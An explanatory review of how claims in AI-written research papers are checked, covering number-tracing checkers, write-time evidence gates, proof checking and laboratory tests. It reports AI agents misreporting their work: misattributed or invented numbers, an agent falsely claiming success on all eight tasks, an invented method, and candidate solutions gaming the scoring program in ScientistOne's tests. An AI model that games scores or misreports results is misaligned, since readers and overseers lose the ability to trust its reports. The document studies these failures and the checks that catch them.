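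Another paper reports a result of 0.1000 for an encoder, a program that condenses raw sensor data. This value matches 24 entries, so a plain search would accept it. The best-scoring entry is a setting in a training configuration file. Its score of 0.11 is just below the threshold, so the checker leaves the claim unattributed. This was correct, since the human label was "wrong source".

### How far to trust each verdict

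Alfaqeeh and colleagues set the two thresholds before they labelled any claims. Of the 211 labelled results, the checker certified 85, and 78 of those were traceable (92 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 84 to 97 per cent). In eight papers held back until the checker was final, 27 of 29 certified claims were traceable. The researchers deliberately included extra certified claims in their samples; after correcting for this, the checker certifies about 23 per cent of the results in a paper.

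These figures depend on the human labels. Two members of the research team independently labelled 48 of the claims and agreed on 45. Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, was 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It was 0.75 before the first annotator revised four labels that broke the written rules. In all four cases the second annotator had already chosen the revised label. In earlier work, the first annotator chose the same label for only 15 of 20 claims on a second, blind reading. Every change was towards "wrong source", so some labels in the first sample may be too generous.

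The context score is mainly responsible for excluding misattributed numbers. Removing the decoys left the share of passing claims that were traceable at 92 per cent and raised the share of traceable claims that the checker found from 49 to 60 per cent. A user worried only about misattribution could therefore leave them out, but the decoys reduced the share of deliberately altered numbers that passed from 18.9 to 1.3 per cent.

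Most claims that the checker did not certify were still traceable. In the held-back papers the share was 57 per cent, only about 12 percentage points below the share for all results, and in the earlier sample it was 72 per cent. Failure to verify a number is therefore not useful evidence that it is false, and a person has to check the claim.

The researchers examined 37 traceable claims that the checker had missed. In 18 cases, a wrong entry scored highest, often a log line or an entry with a vague label. In 13, the right entry scored highest but fell just below the threshold, usually because the sentence reported several numbers and the words describing the others reduced the overlap. In the remaining six, decoys matched as well as the right entry.

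Nguyen and Bagci had less success with decoys. In their ten repositories, a test that required the real value to beat nearby false ones passed only 7.4 per cent of real numbers and 1.2 per cent of altered ones. This suggests that coverage could be much lower on other projects. However, their matching rules were different, so the result is not a direct test of the other checker.

The checker examined 99 of the benchmark's papers, which contained 14,577 numbers in total. It certified an average of 76 per cent of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63 per cent in GPT-5.6 Sol's. The averages for the other seven agents were between 8 and 17 per cent. Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that the two OpenAI agents report more traceable numbers. They found no sign that the checker recognises traceable numbers more easily in some agents' files than in others.

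That last point is hard to reconcile with the figures. If 92 per cent of the certifications for GPT-6 Astra are right, the checker recognised at least 70 per cent of that agent's traceable numbers, about twice its usual rate. Part of the gap between agents probably comes from clearer labels or simpler sentences. The GPT-6 Astra figure is also based on only four papers.

The benchmark's judge gave Claude Opus 5.5 high integrity scores, but the checker certified only 14 per cent of its numbers. The judge applies about 2.4 number-tracing criteria per paper, so it may have checked a few correct headline values and missed problems elsewhere. The checker's limits may also explain the low percentage. When the researchers examined 14 uncertified numbers from this agent, they found some that were traceable but appeared in sentences crowded with other numbers, and some that the agent had calculated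 while writing and never saved.

### A language model with the same evidence

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the labelling guide, the text around each number and the three best-matching entries, and asked it to choose a label. It recognised 95 per cent of the traceable claims, far more than the checker. But it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported claims, all of them misattributed numbers, while the checker accepted seven.

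A claim that the model accepts is still about as likely to be sound as one the checker certifies. On the 129 claims that the researchers had not used to tune any method, both were right in 89 per cent of their acceptances. The model accepted 11 bad claims and the checker six, but the model also accepted many more good ones. Either is suitable for someone who wants to rely on a few numbers, but the checker is better for keeping misattributed numbers out of a paper.

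The checker and the model work better together. Of the 52 claims that both accepted, 51 were traceable. Among the claims the checker did not certify, the model was right about 80 per cent of those it classified as traceable. The researchers therefore suggest using the checker to certify what it can and the model to sort the rest for human review. The model relied on the checker's search to supply the three entries, so it could not fully replace the checker.

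Sentence embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, did worse than counting shared words. At the same precision, embeddings certified 21 of the 129 claims, compared with 57 for the checker. The correct file label often differs from a wrong one by a single term, such as "std" (standard deviation) instead of "mean", and embeddings are poor at detecting such small differences.

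### Tests that need only the paper

Psychologists were checking published numbers by computer well before language models wrote papers. They rarely had the underlying files, so they used tools such as statcheck and GRIM to test whether the numbers in a paper were consistent with each other.

Statcheck is a program that recalculates p-values in published articles. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect, and psychologists usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value can be calculated from the test statistic and its degrees of freedom (which depend on the sample size), and papers normally report both. Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015) describe the procedure in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*. Statcheck converts an article to plain text, finds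 results in the American Psychological Association's standard format, recalculates each p-value and compares it with the printed one.

The program allows for rounding. Suppose a paper reports a t statistic of 2.0 with 28 degrees of freedom and a p-value below 0.05. The p-value recalculated from 2.0 is 0.055, but the 2.0 could have been rounded from any value between 1.95 and 2.05, which gives p-values between 0.0498 and 0.0613. Part of that range is below 0.05, so the program accepts the reported result.

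Nuijten and colleagues ran statcheck on more than 250,000 results from eight psychology journals. Half of the papers with results that statcheck could read had at least one inconsistent p-value, and one in eight had an error that might have changed whether a result counted as significant.

Statcheck misses many results and inconsistencies. In a comparison with a manual check of 49 articles, it could read 67.5 per cent of the results. In 2017, *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* (Schmidt, 2016) added an estimate, based on the statcheck developers' own data, that 60 per cent of the program's flags were correct and that it found 52 per cent of the real inconsistencies. *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker* (2024) argues that almost any departure from the expected format makes the program skip a result, and that it misses most results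 in tables. It also cites a study by two of statcheck's developers in which reporting errors fell at journals that used the program during peer review.

GRIM tests whether a reported average is possible. *The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) gives an invented example in which 28 people rate a statement from 1 to 7 and the reported average is 5.19. The ratings are whole numbers, so their total is too. A total of 145 gives an average of 5.18 and a total of 146 gives 5.21, so no set of answers gives 5.19. To run the test, a checker multiplies the reported average by the number of people, rounds to the nearest whole number, divides by the number of people again, and sees whether the result matches the reported average.

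Brown and Heathers applied GRIM to 71 suitable psychology articles and found at least one impossible average in 36 of them. They asked for the data behind 21 articles and received nine datasets, all of which confirmed an error.

The same arithmetic applies to a classifier's accuracy. On 500 test photographs, 456 correct answers give 91.2 per cent and 457 give 91.4 per cent, so 91.3 per cent is impossible. But an average over three seeds comes from 1,500 answers, so every value with one decimal place is possible. GRIM also can't show whether a possible value such as 91.2 came from the skipping rule or its rival.

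Consistency tests detect only mathematically impossible numbers, which is a serious limit for machine-written papers because their misattributed numbers are usually possible. In the 144 papers that Chen and colleagues checked with FABSCORE, 206 reported values did not match the results. About 86 per cent of these contradicted a stored log or result file, while only 3 per cent were mathematically impossible. Consistency tests are still useful when a paper comes without files, since a mathematically impossible number is wrong whatever the logs contain.

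### What a certified number leaves open

A certified number matches a recorded result whose label fits the sentence where the number appears, but the experiment may still be flawed, or the result may be the luckiest of ten attempts. The check also ignores whole numbers, so a paper could have every decimal certified and still misreport how many rounds of training were run. One paper in the benchmark reported 400 rounds when the log recorded 320.

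Certification also doesn't show how the number got into the result file. The script behind one paper that Chen and colleagues checked drew a success rate at random. Such a script can save a well-labelled result, which the checker could then certify.

It can also be unclear which version of the code produced a result. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* describes a case in which the auditors had copies of the source code and digital fingerprints showing that the copies were identical, but nothing connecting either copy to the saved runs. They recorded the claim as unverifiable, without concluding that the wrong code had run. Software that logs each run's settings partly helps, but Ding and colleagues point out that such logs do not show whether the paper describes those settings correctly, or whether the program calculated the score on the data named in the paper.

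Rerunning the experiment would expose some of these problems, but code can reproduce a number exactly and still use a different method from the one described. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, therefore built a tool that both reads and runs the code. Of the 188 repositories produced by AI agents that they started with, they had to exclude 92 for lack of evidence. In 79 of those, the data or the trained model was no longer available.

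## Recording the evidence while the paper is being written

The easiest time to record where a number came from is when the system writes it into a sentence. Anyone who wants to trace it later has to search the files, and the decoy-based checker could certify only about 23 per cent of the results in a paper that way. Several pipelines therefore store the evidence for each claim during drafting, and some stop when a claim has no evidence.

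### Links from the text to the code

An early example is data-to-paper, a program developed mainly at the Technion in Israel and described in *Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers* (Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues, 2024). Given a dataset and a description of its contents, the program chooses a hypothesis, writes the analysis code and drafts a paper. The whole process takes about an hour and has 17 steps. Each step is a separate conversation with ChatGPT that contains only the earlier outputs it needs, so the program can track which numbers it has given the model and where they came from.

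In the finished manuscript, a number in the text is a clickable link to an appendix note that gives its formula. The note links to the table holding the formula's values, the table links to the output file its data came from, and the output file links to the lines of code that wrote it.

Suppose the invented paper on mislabelled photographs reports that the skipping rule gains 2.1 percentage points over standard training. The figure 2.1 might not appear in the logs, because the system calculated it while writing. The note would show the calculation, 91.2 − 89.1, and a reader could trace both accuracies back to the code.

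Ifargan and colleagues ran the program ten times on two public datasets without giving it a research goal, and read the resulting papers closely. The tables matched the analysis in all ten. Eight papers were sound apart from minor wording problems, and two had fundamental errors. One, on health survey data, drew conclusions that went beyond a correct analysis. The other, on Twitter interactions between members of the US Congress, relied on a faulty analysis. The links could help a reader find the faulty code faster but could not show that it was faulty.

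The team also gave the program the goals and data of two published medical studies and ran it ten times on each. The simpler study examined a policy change in a neonatal intensive care unit. All ten analyses were correct, but two of the papers misinterpreted the results, one badly enough to change its overall conclusion. The other study compared several machine-learning models that predict how deep to place a breathing tube in a child. With the original goal, 90 per cent of the papers were wrong, compared with 10 to 20 per cent when the goal was nearly the same but included fewer models to compare.

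Ifargan and colleagues report that 80 to 90 per cent of papers on simple goals had no major errors. On the harder goal, a person had to give only two or three one-sentence comments, usually about the code, to get accurate papers. These rates come from small samples and from ChatGPT models whose training data ended in September 2021, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

### One claim in ScientistOne's writing loop

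ScientistOne, the Google system that led the five-system audit, records evidence for citations and descriptions of methods as well as for numbers. When it starts writing, it has a research brief based on up to 100 full papers, an experiment log, the official scores, the code and the ablation results. Meng and colleagues describe the writing stage, which the photograph project can again illustrate.

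A language model reads all this material and writes an outline in which every factual claim has a tag identifying its evidence. One line of the outline is "The skipping rule reaches 91.2 per cent accuracy, far ahead of the 89.1 per cent from standard training." The tag on the first figure points to a line in the experiment log.

Software then checks the tags against fixed rules, without using a language model. The headline score must match the best run, every file named in a tag must exist, and a competing method's score must appear in the research brief or be labeled "estimated". Here 91.2 passes, but 89.1 is not in the brief, so the software labels it "estimated".

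Next, a language model checks the whole outline for contradictions, exaggeration, and missing or unfair comparisons. It might flag "far ahead" as too strong for a gap of two points. Another call to the model rewrites the outline to address both sets of complaints, changing the line to "about two points above an estimated 89.1 per cent". This cycle of testing, criticism and repair runs at most twice. If too few claims have support after that, the system abandons the paper.

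The system then writes the paper one section at a time, tagging each sentence that contains a number or a citation with its source. Writing can introduce new errors, so a component called the Claim Verifier checks every claim in the draft against its tag. If the abstract gives the accuracy as 98.2 per cent but the tagged log line has 91.2, the verifier flags the sentence. For a citation, a language model judges whether the abstract of the cited work supports the sentence. For a statement about the method, the verifier compares the wording with the tagged part of the experiment log. A last pass corrects the flagged sentences, removes unsupported claims, and deletes all the tags. A draft that still has serious violations does not become the final paper.

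Because of that deletion, a reader of the finished paper has no links to follow. The evidence chains remain in ScientistOne's working files, whereas data-to-paper puts its own in the manuscript.

### How much the tracing shows

In ScientistOne's 15 papers, the verifier extracted 639 numerical claims and matched 627 (98.1 per cent) to the log. Meng and colleagues inspected the other 12 and concluded that at most two to four were real mismatches. The rest were mostly extraction errors, such as treating the 80 in "80GB GPU" as an experimental result.

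The test behind this figure is lenient. A number passes if it is within 5 per cent of a value on the tagged line or up to three lines away. In the example, the verifier would reject 98.2 but accept 92.1, which is only 1 per cent too high. It could also accept 91.2 with a tag pointing to the rival's 89.1, because it doesn't check what each value measures. The writing model chooses the tag, so a real result from the wrong experiment can pass if the tag points to that experiment too. This kind of misattribution accounted for most of the unsupported numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found in other agents' papers.

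The check on methods is weaker still. It missed the invented "neuro-symbolic solver" that the audit found in one of ScientistOne's papers. Meng and colleagues say the verifier catches nearly all such cases by comparing the method with the code, but they give no count. Their technical appendix describes a different test, which looks for wording shared by a sentence in the paper and the experiment log. One plausible explanation for the failure is that the agent had already used grand language in its log, so the sentence matched the log but still misdescribed the code.

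ScientistOne's papers also did better in automated review. ScholarPeer, a reviewing system built on a Gemini model, gave them an average of 4.5 out of 10 and accepted 6 of 15. The next best system, AI-Researcher, averaged 3.4 and had two papers accepted. The five systems' solutions performed about equally well, so Meng and colleagues attribute the difference to what the systems did after finding them, and especially to the verifier.

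This is weak evidence for the verifier, because ScientistOne also reads far more literature than its rivals and runs its own ablations. The researchers made an error in adapting The AI Scientist-v2 that left its papers without figures. Several of ScholarPeer's developers also worked on ScientistOne. ScientistOne's scores varied widely, and its three papers on one problem got 1, 3 and 8. The rejected papers tended to contain phrases such as "near-optimal", which the verifier cannot compare with a logged value.

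No experiment compares ScientistOne with and without the verifier. The extra tests in the appendices vary how widely and how long the system searches for a solution. In one of them, on the audit's table-arranging task, almost none of the candidate solutions gamed the score when the system could call the scoring program 100 times, but about half did with 200 calls and about 70 per cent with 500. Each figure comes from a single run. Tracing cannot solve this problem, because a gamed score enters the log like any other and claims about it trace perfectly. ScientistOne has a separate filter for such solutions, but it let at least one through in the main experiment.

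### Systems that refuse to continue

Telling an agent to be careful does not reliably stop it from falsely claiming success. Ding and colleagues cite a study called EviBound, in which an agent working from instructions alone reported success on all eight tasks, but none of the eight passed verification. The false claims stopped only when the researchers added gates, which are checks an agent must pass before it can continue.

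Three recent systems use gates in different ways. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* presents XCIENTIST, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. *EviGraph* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of the same name from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes the design of a pipeline that did poorly in Google's audit.

| System | What it records | What blocks progress |
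|---|---|---|
| XCIENTIST | A contract for each stage, listing the code, comparisons and files it must produce | A separate validator finds that the files do not meet the contract |
| EviGraph | A graph that links each hypothesis to an experiment, a finding and a claim | A claim meant for the paper lacks a complete and valid path |
| AutoResearchClaw | A register of every value the experiments produced | The abstract, experiments or results section contains a number that is not in the register |

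### XCIENTIST's contracts

In XCIENTIST, one agent carries out each stage and another inspects the resulting files. A written progress report does not count. If the files fall short, the first agent must repair them, up to a set number of rounds. If it reaches that limit without passing, the system records that it stopped there and does not mark the work as validated. The coding stage must end with a full run on the real data and model. The code must also let a tester switch off each component of the method, and the plan must include one test per component with that component switched off.

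A project on traffic forecasting shows how tests can change the research. It was meant to correct the predictions of an existing model, Graph WaveNet. The first version replaced Graph WaveNet instead and performed worse, so later versions restored it. Switching off one filter in the correction then changed the average error by only 0.0019, and the system replaced that filter with another component. In another project, on memory for AI agents, some of the component tests were missing. The finished system answered questions better than the one it started from, but the team could not say which changes were responsible.

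The developers audited the claims from three such projects and compared them with claims by three other systems, including The AI Scientist-v2. They checked whether the cited source supported the idea, whether the code matched the design, and whether the experiment supported the conclusion. For each project and each question, they calculated the share of claims that the evidence contradicted ("drifted" claims) or that could not be verified. These rates ranged from 3.6 to 16.7 per cent for XCIENTIST and from 10 to 100 per cent for the other systems.

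In total, XCIENTIST had 29 failures in 362 records, and the others had 186 in 344. Only 3 of the 29 and 14 of the 186 were confirmed contradictions. For the remaining claims, the auditors could not find enough evidence either way within a fixed budget.

GPT-6 Astra then searched more widely for evidence on the unverifiable records. It found support for 22 of XCIENTIST's 26 and 113 of the other systems' 172, so most of those claims had been sound but hard to check. It also found one new contradiction for XCIENTIST and 34 for the others. Including the earlier contradictions, the confirmed rate is about 1 per cent for XCIENTIST and 14 per cent for the others, so tidier files explain only part of the difference.

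How much the contracts contributed remains unknown. The developers audited their own system, the four systems made different claims, and nobody tested XCIENTIST with only the contracts removed. The labels are also uncertain. People who reviewed 20 of them changed six, mostly because they found run records that the automated audit had missed.

### EviGraph's paths

EviGraph keeps its research in a graph with six kinds of node: a problem, a gap in earlier work, a hypothesis, an experiment, a finding and a claim. A language model inspects the links between them. In one run, the experiment worked and every stage finished, but the hypothesis didn't address the gap. The gap was about overcomplicated classifiers, and the hypothesis was about attention patterns inside a language model. The system rewrote the hypothesis and then redid the experiment, finding and claim that depended on it. If a repair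 creates more weak points than it removes, or breaks a previously valid path, the system returns to an earlier version of the graph.

The writing agent may start only when every claim in the graph has a valid path. But when Ren and colleagues checked the finished papers, they could trace only 37.85 per cent of the claims to evidence from the run. The share was 27 per cent for AutoResearchClaw and 14.4 per cent for NanoResearch, two rival systems.

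Ren and colleagues point out that the language model that extracted the claims for this check included broad or implicit ones that are hard to tie to any evidence. That would lower the figure for every system. The design also has a gap, because the gate applies to the claims in the graph, and the agent that turns the graph into prose can add others. A final reviewer, also a language model, is supposed to catch these.

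Even with the graph, EviGraph also reported experimental values less accurately than NanoResearch, which relies on repeated revision with feedback from a simulated scientist. About 88 per cent of the values in EviGraph's papers matched the run records, compared with 96 per cent for NanoResearch. Ren and colleagues did not test EviGraph's parts separately, because they consider the parts too closely connected for the results to be meaningful.

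### AutoResearchClaw's register

AutoResearchClaw builds a register of averages, standard deviations and results for individual seeds from its experiments, sorted by experimental condition. The writing agent can read the register but not change it, and software uses it to fill in the results tables. After drafting, a verifier compares every number in the text with the register. If a number in the abstract, the experiments or the results has no match, the system rejects the draft. Elsewhere in the paper, it replaces unmatched numbers with a visible placeholder. The last of the system's 23 stages checks only citations. The system looks up each reference in scholarly databases and removes the ones it classifies as hallucinated.

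Liu and colleagues tested this check by removing it, which the developers of the other three systems did not do. They had AutoResearchClaw write papers on ten topics and kept the best-scoring of three attempts at each. With the check in place, an automated judge accepted three of the ten papers, and a manual audit found no invented values in any of them. Without it, the judge accepted five, but three contained values not recorded in any run.

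Ten topics are too few for a precise estimate, but based on this result, a developer who judged the two versions by acceptance rate alone would turn the check off.

The register does not ensure that the numbers are meaningful. One paper compared eight methods of cross-validation, a family of techniques for estimating how well a model will do on new data. A flaw in the experiment made the measured bias exactly zero for all eight. The paper passed the check because the zeros were real measurements, but it could not show any difference between the methods. In another run on the same topic, a person told the system to confirm that the methods gave different outcomes, and the finished paper had a usable comparison.

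Human advice helped most when some of it came before the experiments. Papers written without human help scored an average of 4.0 out of 10. The average was 5.1 when a person advised only after the experiments, and 7.3 when a person advised at six points, some before the experiments and some after. Late advice could make the claims match the results, but it could not supply evidence the experiments hadn't produced. An automated check at the writing stage has the same limit.

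Outside measurements of AutoResearchClaw are much less favourable than its developers' own. Ren and colleagues found that only 53 per cent of the values in its papers matched the run records, and Google's audit could reproduce only 5 of 12 headline scores. Part of the gap arises because the three teams used different language models, and because Google reran the code, while the register only records what earlier runs produced. Ren and colleagues and the Google team were also testing a competitor. Still, a check that rejects unmatched numbers in the main sections should not leave nearly half of all values unmatched. Either it misses many of them, or Ren and colleagues counted matches very differently from the developers.

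### Checks during writing and checks afterwards

A check during writing can keep an error out of the paper. If a number has no source, the system can still rerun the experiment, correct the sentence or drop the claim. An auditor who finds the same problem months later can only report it, and may not be able to tell a false number from a true one whose log has been lost.

Write-time checks are weak because they rely on the system's own records. ScientistOne's verifier compares the draft with a log written by another agent in the same pipeline, and the same Gemini model produced the code and the paper. Google's later audit caught the invented solver that the verifier had passed, because it compared the paper with the code itself.

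A developer can reduce this dependence by keeping some of the evidence out of the agents' control. AutoResearchClaw, for example, records its measurements through scoring code that the experiment scripts cannot change.

Post-hoc audits don't depend on how a paper was made, so they can compare systems that keep no evidence chains at all. But they need the files, and developers often release too few of them. The survey by Ding and colleagues counted what the developers of 24 systems had disclosed:

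| What the developers disclosed | Systems, of 24 |
|---|---|
| Code | 20 |
| Prompts | 17 |
| How they selected the reported result | 16 |
| Seeds or execution traces | 9 |
| Any method of checking that the results were new | 9 |

The counts for released files are fairly dependable. A second person reclassified ten of the systems from their abstracts alone and agreed with the first in 90 per cent of cases on which files were available. The two agreed in only 60 per cent of cases on how developers selected results and on how developers checked novelty. Ding and colleagues did not test whether any of the released code still runs.

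These figures describe what developers made public about their systems. A laboratory that runs a pipeline has all the files and can use both kinds of check, but a journal reviewer has only what the authors send.

Ding and colleagues therefore propose a reporting checklist for reviewers that links each disclosure to the failure it helps expose and states the minimum evidence a reviewer should accept. Reviewers also need some information that an evidence chain cannot provide, such as how many attempts the authors made before choosing the result they reported. But a system that records evidence while writing has already collected most of what reviewers need for numbers and citations. ScientistOne's developers could supply much of this evidence by publishing the tags and the log they point to, instead of deleting the tags from the final draft.

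## Testing whether the finding itself is true

Even if the paper on mislabelled photographs passes every check described so far, its skipping rule may be no better than standard training on any other collection of photographs. The original runs used only one collection, so their records cannot settle this, and someone has to test the finding itself.

### Which tests are strongest

Ding and colleagues rank tests by whether a pass guarantees that the claim is true and by how hard it is for a system to pass without being right. Proof checking ranks highest on both criteria, and a model's opinion of its own work ranks lowest. The table applies the same criteria to five common tests, strongest first.

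| Test | What a pass settles | Main cost | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Writing the proof in a formal language; the check itself is quick | The formal statement may not mean what the author intended |
| Executable test | The program gives the required result on the cases tried | Computing time, from seconds to weeks | The program may exploit the scoring code or fail on other cases |
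| Physical experiment | The effect occurred under the conditions of the experiment | Equipment, materials and often months of work | Researchers may misread the measurement |
| Replication on new data | The pattern is not peculiar to the first sample | Collecting the data again | The new data may contain the same bias |
| Expert judgment | An informed person finds the claim sound | The expert's time | A persuasive paper may sway the expert |

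The subject of a finding limits how it can be tested. For example, a formal proof can't show that a drug works. Expert judgment ranks last because good writing can influence a person but not a program's output, even though an expert may have far more understanding of the subject than is built into a test program.

Ding and colleagues give replication no level of its own, and where it ranks depends on what researchers repeat. A second survey can reproduce a misleading correlation from the first if the same hidden cause affects both, so this kind of replication is weaker evidence than an experiment in which researchers change one thing and observe the effect. But a repeated experiment is stronger evidence than a single one. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, 2026) cites the statistician Ronald Fisher, who held in 1935 that one experiment is never enough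 to establish a natural phenomenon, however significant its result. Cornelio and colleagues likewise want major findings to be supported by careful data checks, independent replication and theory together.

### What a proof checker guarantees

The proof assistant Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from earlier steps or from axioms, the basic assumptions of mathematics. A small core program called the kernel performs the final check.

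The guarantee covers the formal statement, which may differ from the theorem in the paper. Suppose a theorem says that every number with a certain property is even, and the formal version accidentally requires the number to be both below 3 and above 5. No such number exists, so the formal statement is trivially true and Lean will accept a very short proof of it. Lean's conventions can cause subtler errors. For the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0, so a formula copied from a paper may mean something different in the code. The kernel cannot detect either problem, because it checks the proof only against the formal statement.

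The code may also leave something unproved. Lean lets a user leave a placeholder for an unfinished step, or add an axiom that assumes the claim to be proved. Readers can find both by having Lean list everything the theorem depends on. The kernel is also software and can have bugs. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, mentions a recent soundness bug, which can let a checker accept a false statement. The post concludes that Lean code is important evidence, but that readers should run some tests before accepting code written by an AI.

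### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other fields. It announced the release in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, along with Lean code for some results and a procedure for revising the papers. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems. OpenAI counts 63 per cent of the 372 as fully solved and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases.

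OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three came with Lean code. If OpenAI had formalised the faulty argument, Lean would have rejected it at the step with the wrong sign. Another 14 proofs needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in research mathematics.

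About 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with some Lean code. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues put the share with a complete Lean certificate at 42 per cent, but warned that nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In November, Xena reported that of 290 theorems with Lean code, about 38 (13 per cent) had code that did not even state the paper's main theorem. theHigherGeometer (2026), who quoted this passage on the social network Mathstodon, believes the manuscript on the homotopy hypothesis, a problem in topology, is another example.

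One of the 38 concerns Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960. The manuscript presents a proof of the conjecture in full generality, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Xena calls the corollary impressive on its own and points out that OpenAI never said the code covered the paper's main theorem. Someone who knew only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code covered that theorem.

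The other 252 theorems still need someone to compare the formal statement with the paper, and Xena says that nobody has yet done such tests systematically. The comparison is usually much less work than checking the whole proof, because the statement and its definitions are far shorter, but it takes a person who knows both the subject and Lean.

More than half of the manuscripts have no Lean code, so readers have to rely on experts. Only ten of the proofs came with the model's prompts and a summary of its attempts, but an expert can judge the others without either because a written proof contains its own evidence. An experimental result with so little documentation would be much harder to check. In 78 of the 372 results, the model found a counterexample, which is easier to verify because a reader only has to confirm that one object has the stated properties.

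### Using counterexamples to redirect a proof

A proof checker can confirm that a step is valid, but a valid step may not help solve the problem. In *Thinking Like a Mathematician*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe how agents that get stuck on a hard step add a condition that would get them past it, then spend the next round trying to prove that condition. The work can drift away from the original problem even if every proof is correct.

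Their system, published in November 2026, divides the search among language-model agents that work at the same time in separate sessions:

- Forward workers prove new results from established ones.
- Backward scouts start from the goal and look for simpler statements that would be enough to prove it.
- Adversarial scouts look for counterexamples, meaning cases that satisfy all the conditions of a proposed step but not its conclusion.

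A separate verifier checks each argument, looks up the results it cites, and returns the argument if it has a gap. Results enter the shared record only if they pass, each with its full proof and links to the results it depends on. A coordinator reads this record and the agents' reports, then decides what to try next and writes down why.

In one project, the system answered a question that the mathematician Joseph Yukich asked in 1989. The question concerns *n* points scattered at random over a square, each holding an equal share of sand, and the least effort needed to spread the sand evenly over the square. Moving sand further takes more effort. As *n* grows, the least effort falls at about the rate of √(log *n*/*n*), and Yukich asked whether the ratio of the two approaches a single positive number. Mathematicians already knew the corresponding number for the surface made by joining opposite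 edges of the square.

The cost can also be calculated by assigning a height to every location, with a limit on the slope, and finding the height map with the best score. On the joined surface, the heights along opposite edges must agree, so the forward workers tried to correct each map near its edges. An adversarial scout then found maps that were already at the slope limit in places where the correction would have to make them steeper. Meanwhile, a backward scout showed that the proof needed to preserve only the average best score, not every map.

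The workers therefore replaced the maps with half the difference between pairs of similar ones. Features that the two maps share cancel out, and what remains is easy to reduce to zero at the edges. The average best score stays the same. For one pattern of random variation, let *M* be the highest score in a group of maps and *m* the lowest. The best half-difference then scores

(*M* − *m*)/2

The reversed pattern is equally likely, and it changes the group's best score from *M* to −*m*. The average of these two scores is also (*M* − *m*)/2. For example, if *M* is 7 and *m* is −3, the group's best scores are 7 and 3, which average 5, and the best half-difference scores 5 for both patterns.

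Lean checked the final theorem, but Huang and colleagues report Lean checks for only some of their results. The system's own verifier is a language model, which may share the author's blind spots even though it runs in a separate session.

The system also proved two other long-standing conjectures, for which an earlier system, Danus, had obtained only conditional results. The two systems ran under different conditions, so the comparison does not show how much the scouts contributed. Huang and colleagues propose a fairer test in which different versions of the system start from the same unfinished proof, with the same model and computing budget.

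### Laboratory tests of proteins, drugs and materials

In laboratory research, generating a candidate and testing it are usually separate steps. Suppose an AI system designs new proteins to bind to a chosen target. A laboratory then makes them, measures whether they bind, and finds that one in ten does.

Even this low success rate would be useful, because a laboratory can test many designs at once. If each design has a 10 per cent chance of binding and the chances are independent, 29 designs give a 95 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9^29). Without the test, a user could not tell the working designs from the much larger number that fail. The test shows only whether a protein attaches to its target. Researchers need further experiments to find out whether it treats a disease or is safe to take.

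Robin, an AI system from 2025, proposed a drug candidate for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of sight loss. Ding and colleagues include it among the systems that test their proposals in a laboratory. But Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that people chose the problem, supplied the data and defined success. A good laboratory result can justify testing a drug in patients, but it cannot show that the drug will help them.

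Researchers can still misinterpret the result of a physical test. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, reported in 2023 that it had made dozens of new inorganic compounds. Ding and colleagues note that critics later questioned how it had identified them. The dispute was about what the lab's powders contained. Chemists usually identify a powder by firing X-rays at it and comparing the resulting pattern with the one they expect. A new compound whose metal atoms sit in a regular order can give nearly the same pattern as a known compound in which those atoms are mixed at random. A close match therefore does not prove that the compound is new, and an automated analysis that misses the difference will report the known compound as a new one.

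Computer predictions can also far outnumber tests. GNoME, a Google DeepMind project, predicted 2.2 million crystal structures. Other researchers had made 736 of them by the time the work appeared. The rest weren't necessarily wrong, since nobody could have tried to make them all. But Bisht and colleagues also cite a review that assessed whether the proposed structures were new, useful and possible to make with current technology. The overwhelming majority failed on at least one count.

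### Trying to break a correlation

Much of agents' data analysis involves no new experiment. Fa and Culjak argue that this makes it very different from programming, where a failed test lets the agent rule out that version of the program. An agent reanalysing a fixed dataset can change which people to include, what to adjust for and which statistical model to use, and each change may produce another publishable pattern.

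To demonstrate this, they gave two agents the same US health survey and opposite goals. One had to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other had to find no such link. Both could make only choices that an epidemiologist might defend. The first agent found that symptoms fell by 0.045 points on a 27-point scale for every extra 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre, with a p-value of 0.0006. The second found essentially no link, with a p-value of 0.855.

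The results conflict less than the p-values suggest. Converted to the first agent's units, the second agent's 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.050 to +0.060, which includes the first agent's estimate of −0.045. The second analysis was also weaker, because the agent was instructed to ignore the survey's sampling design and adjust for very little. Still, each agent reached the main finding it was instructed to produce without inventing any data, and both reports would have passed a check that traced their numbers.

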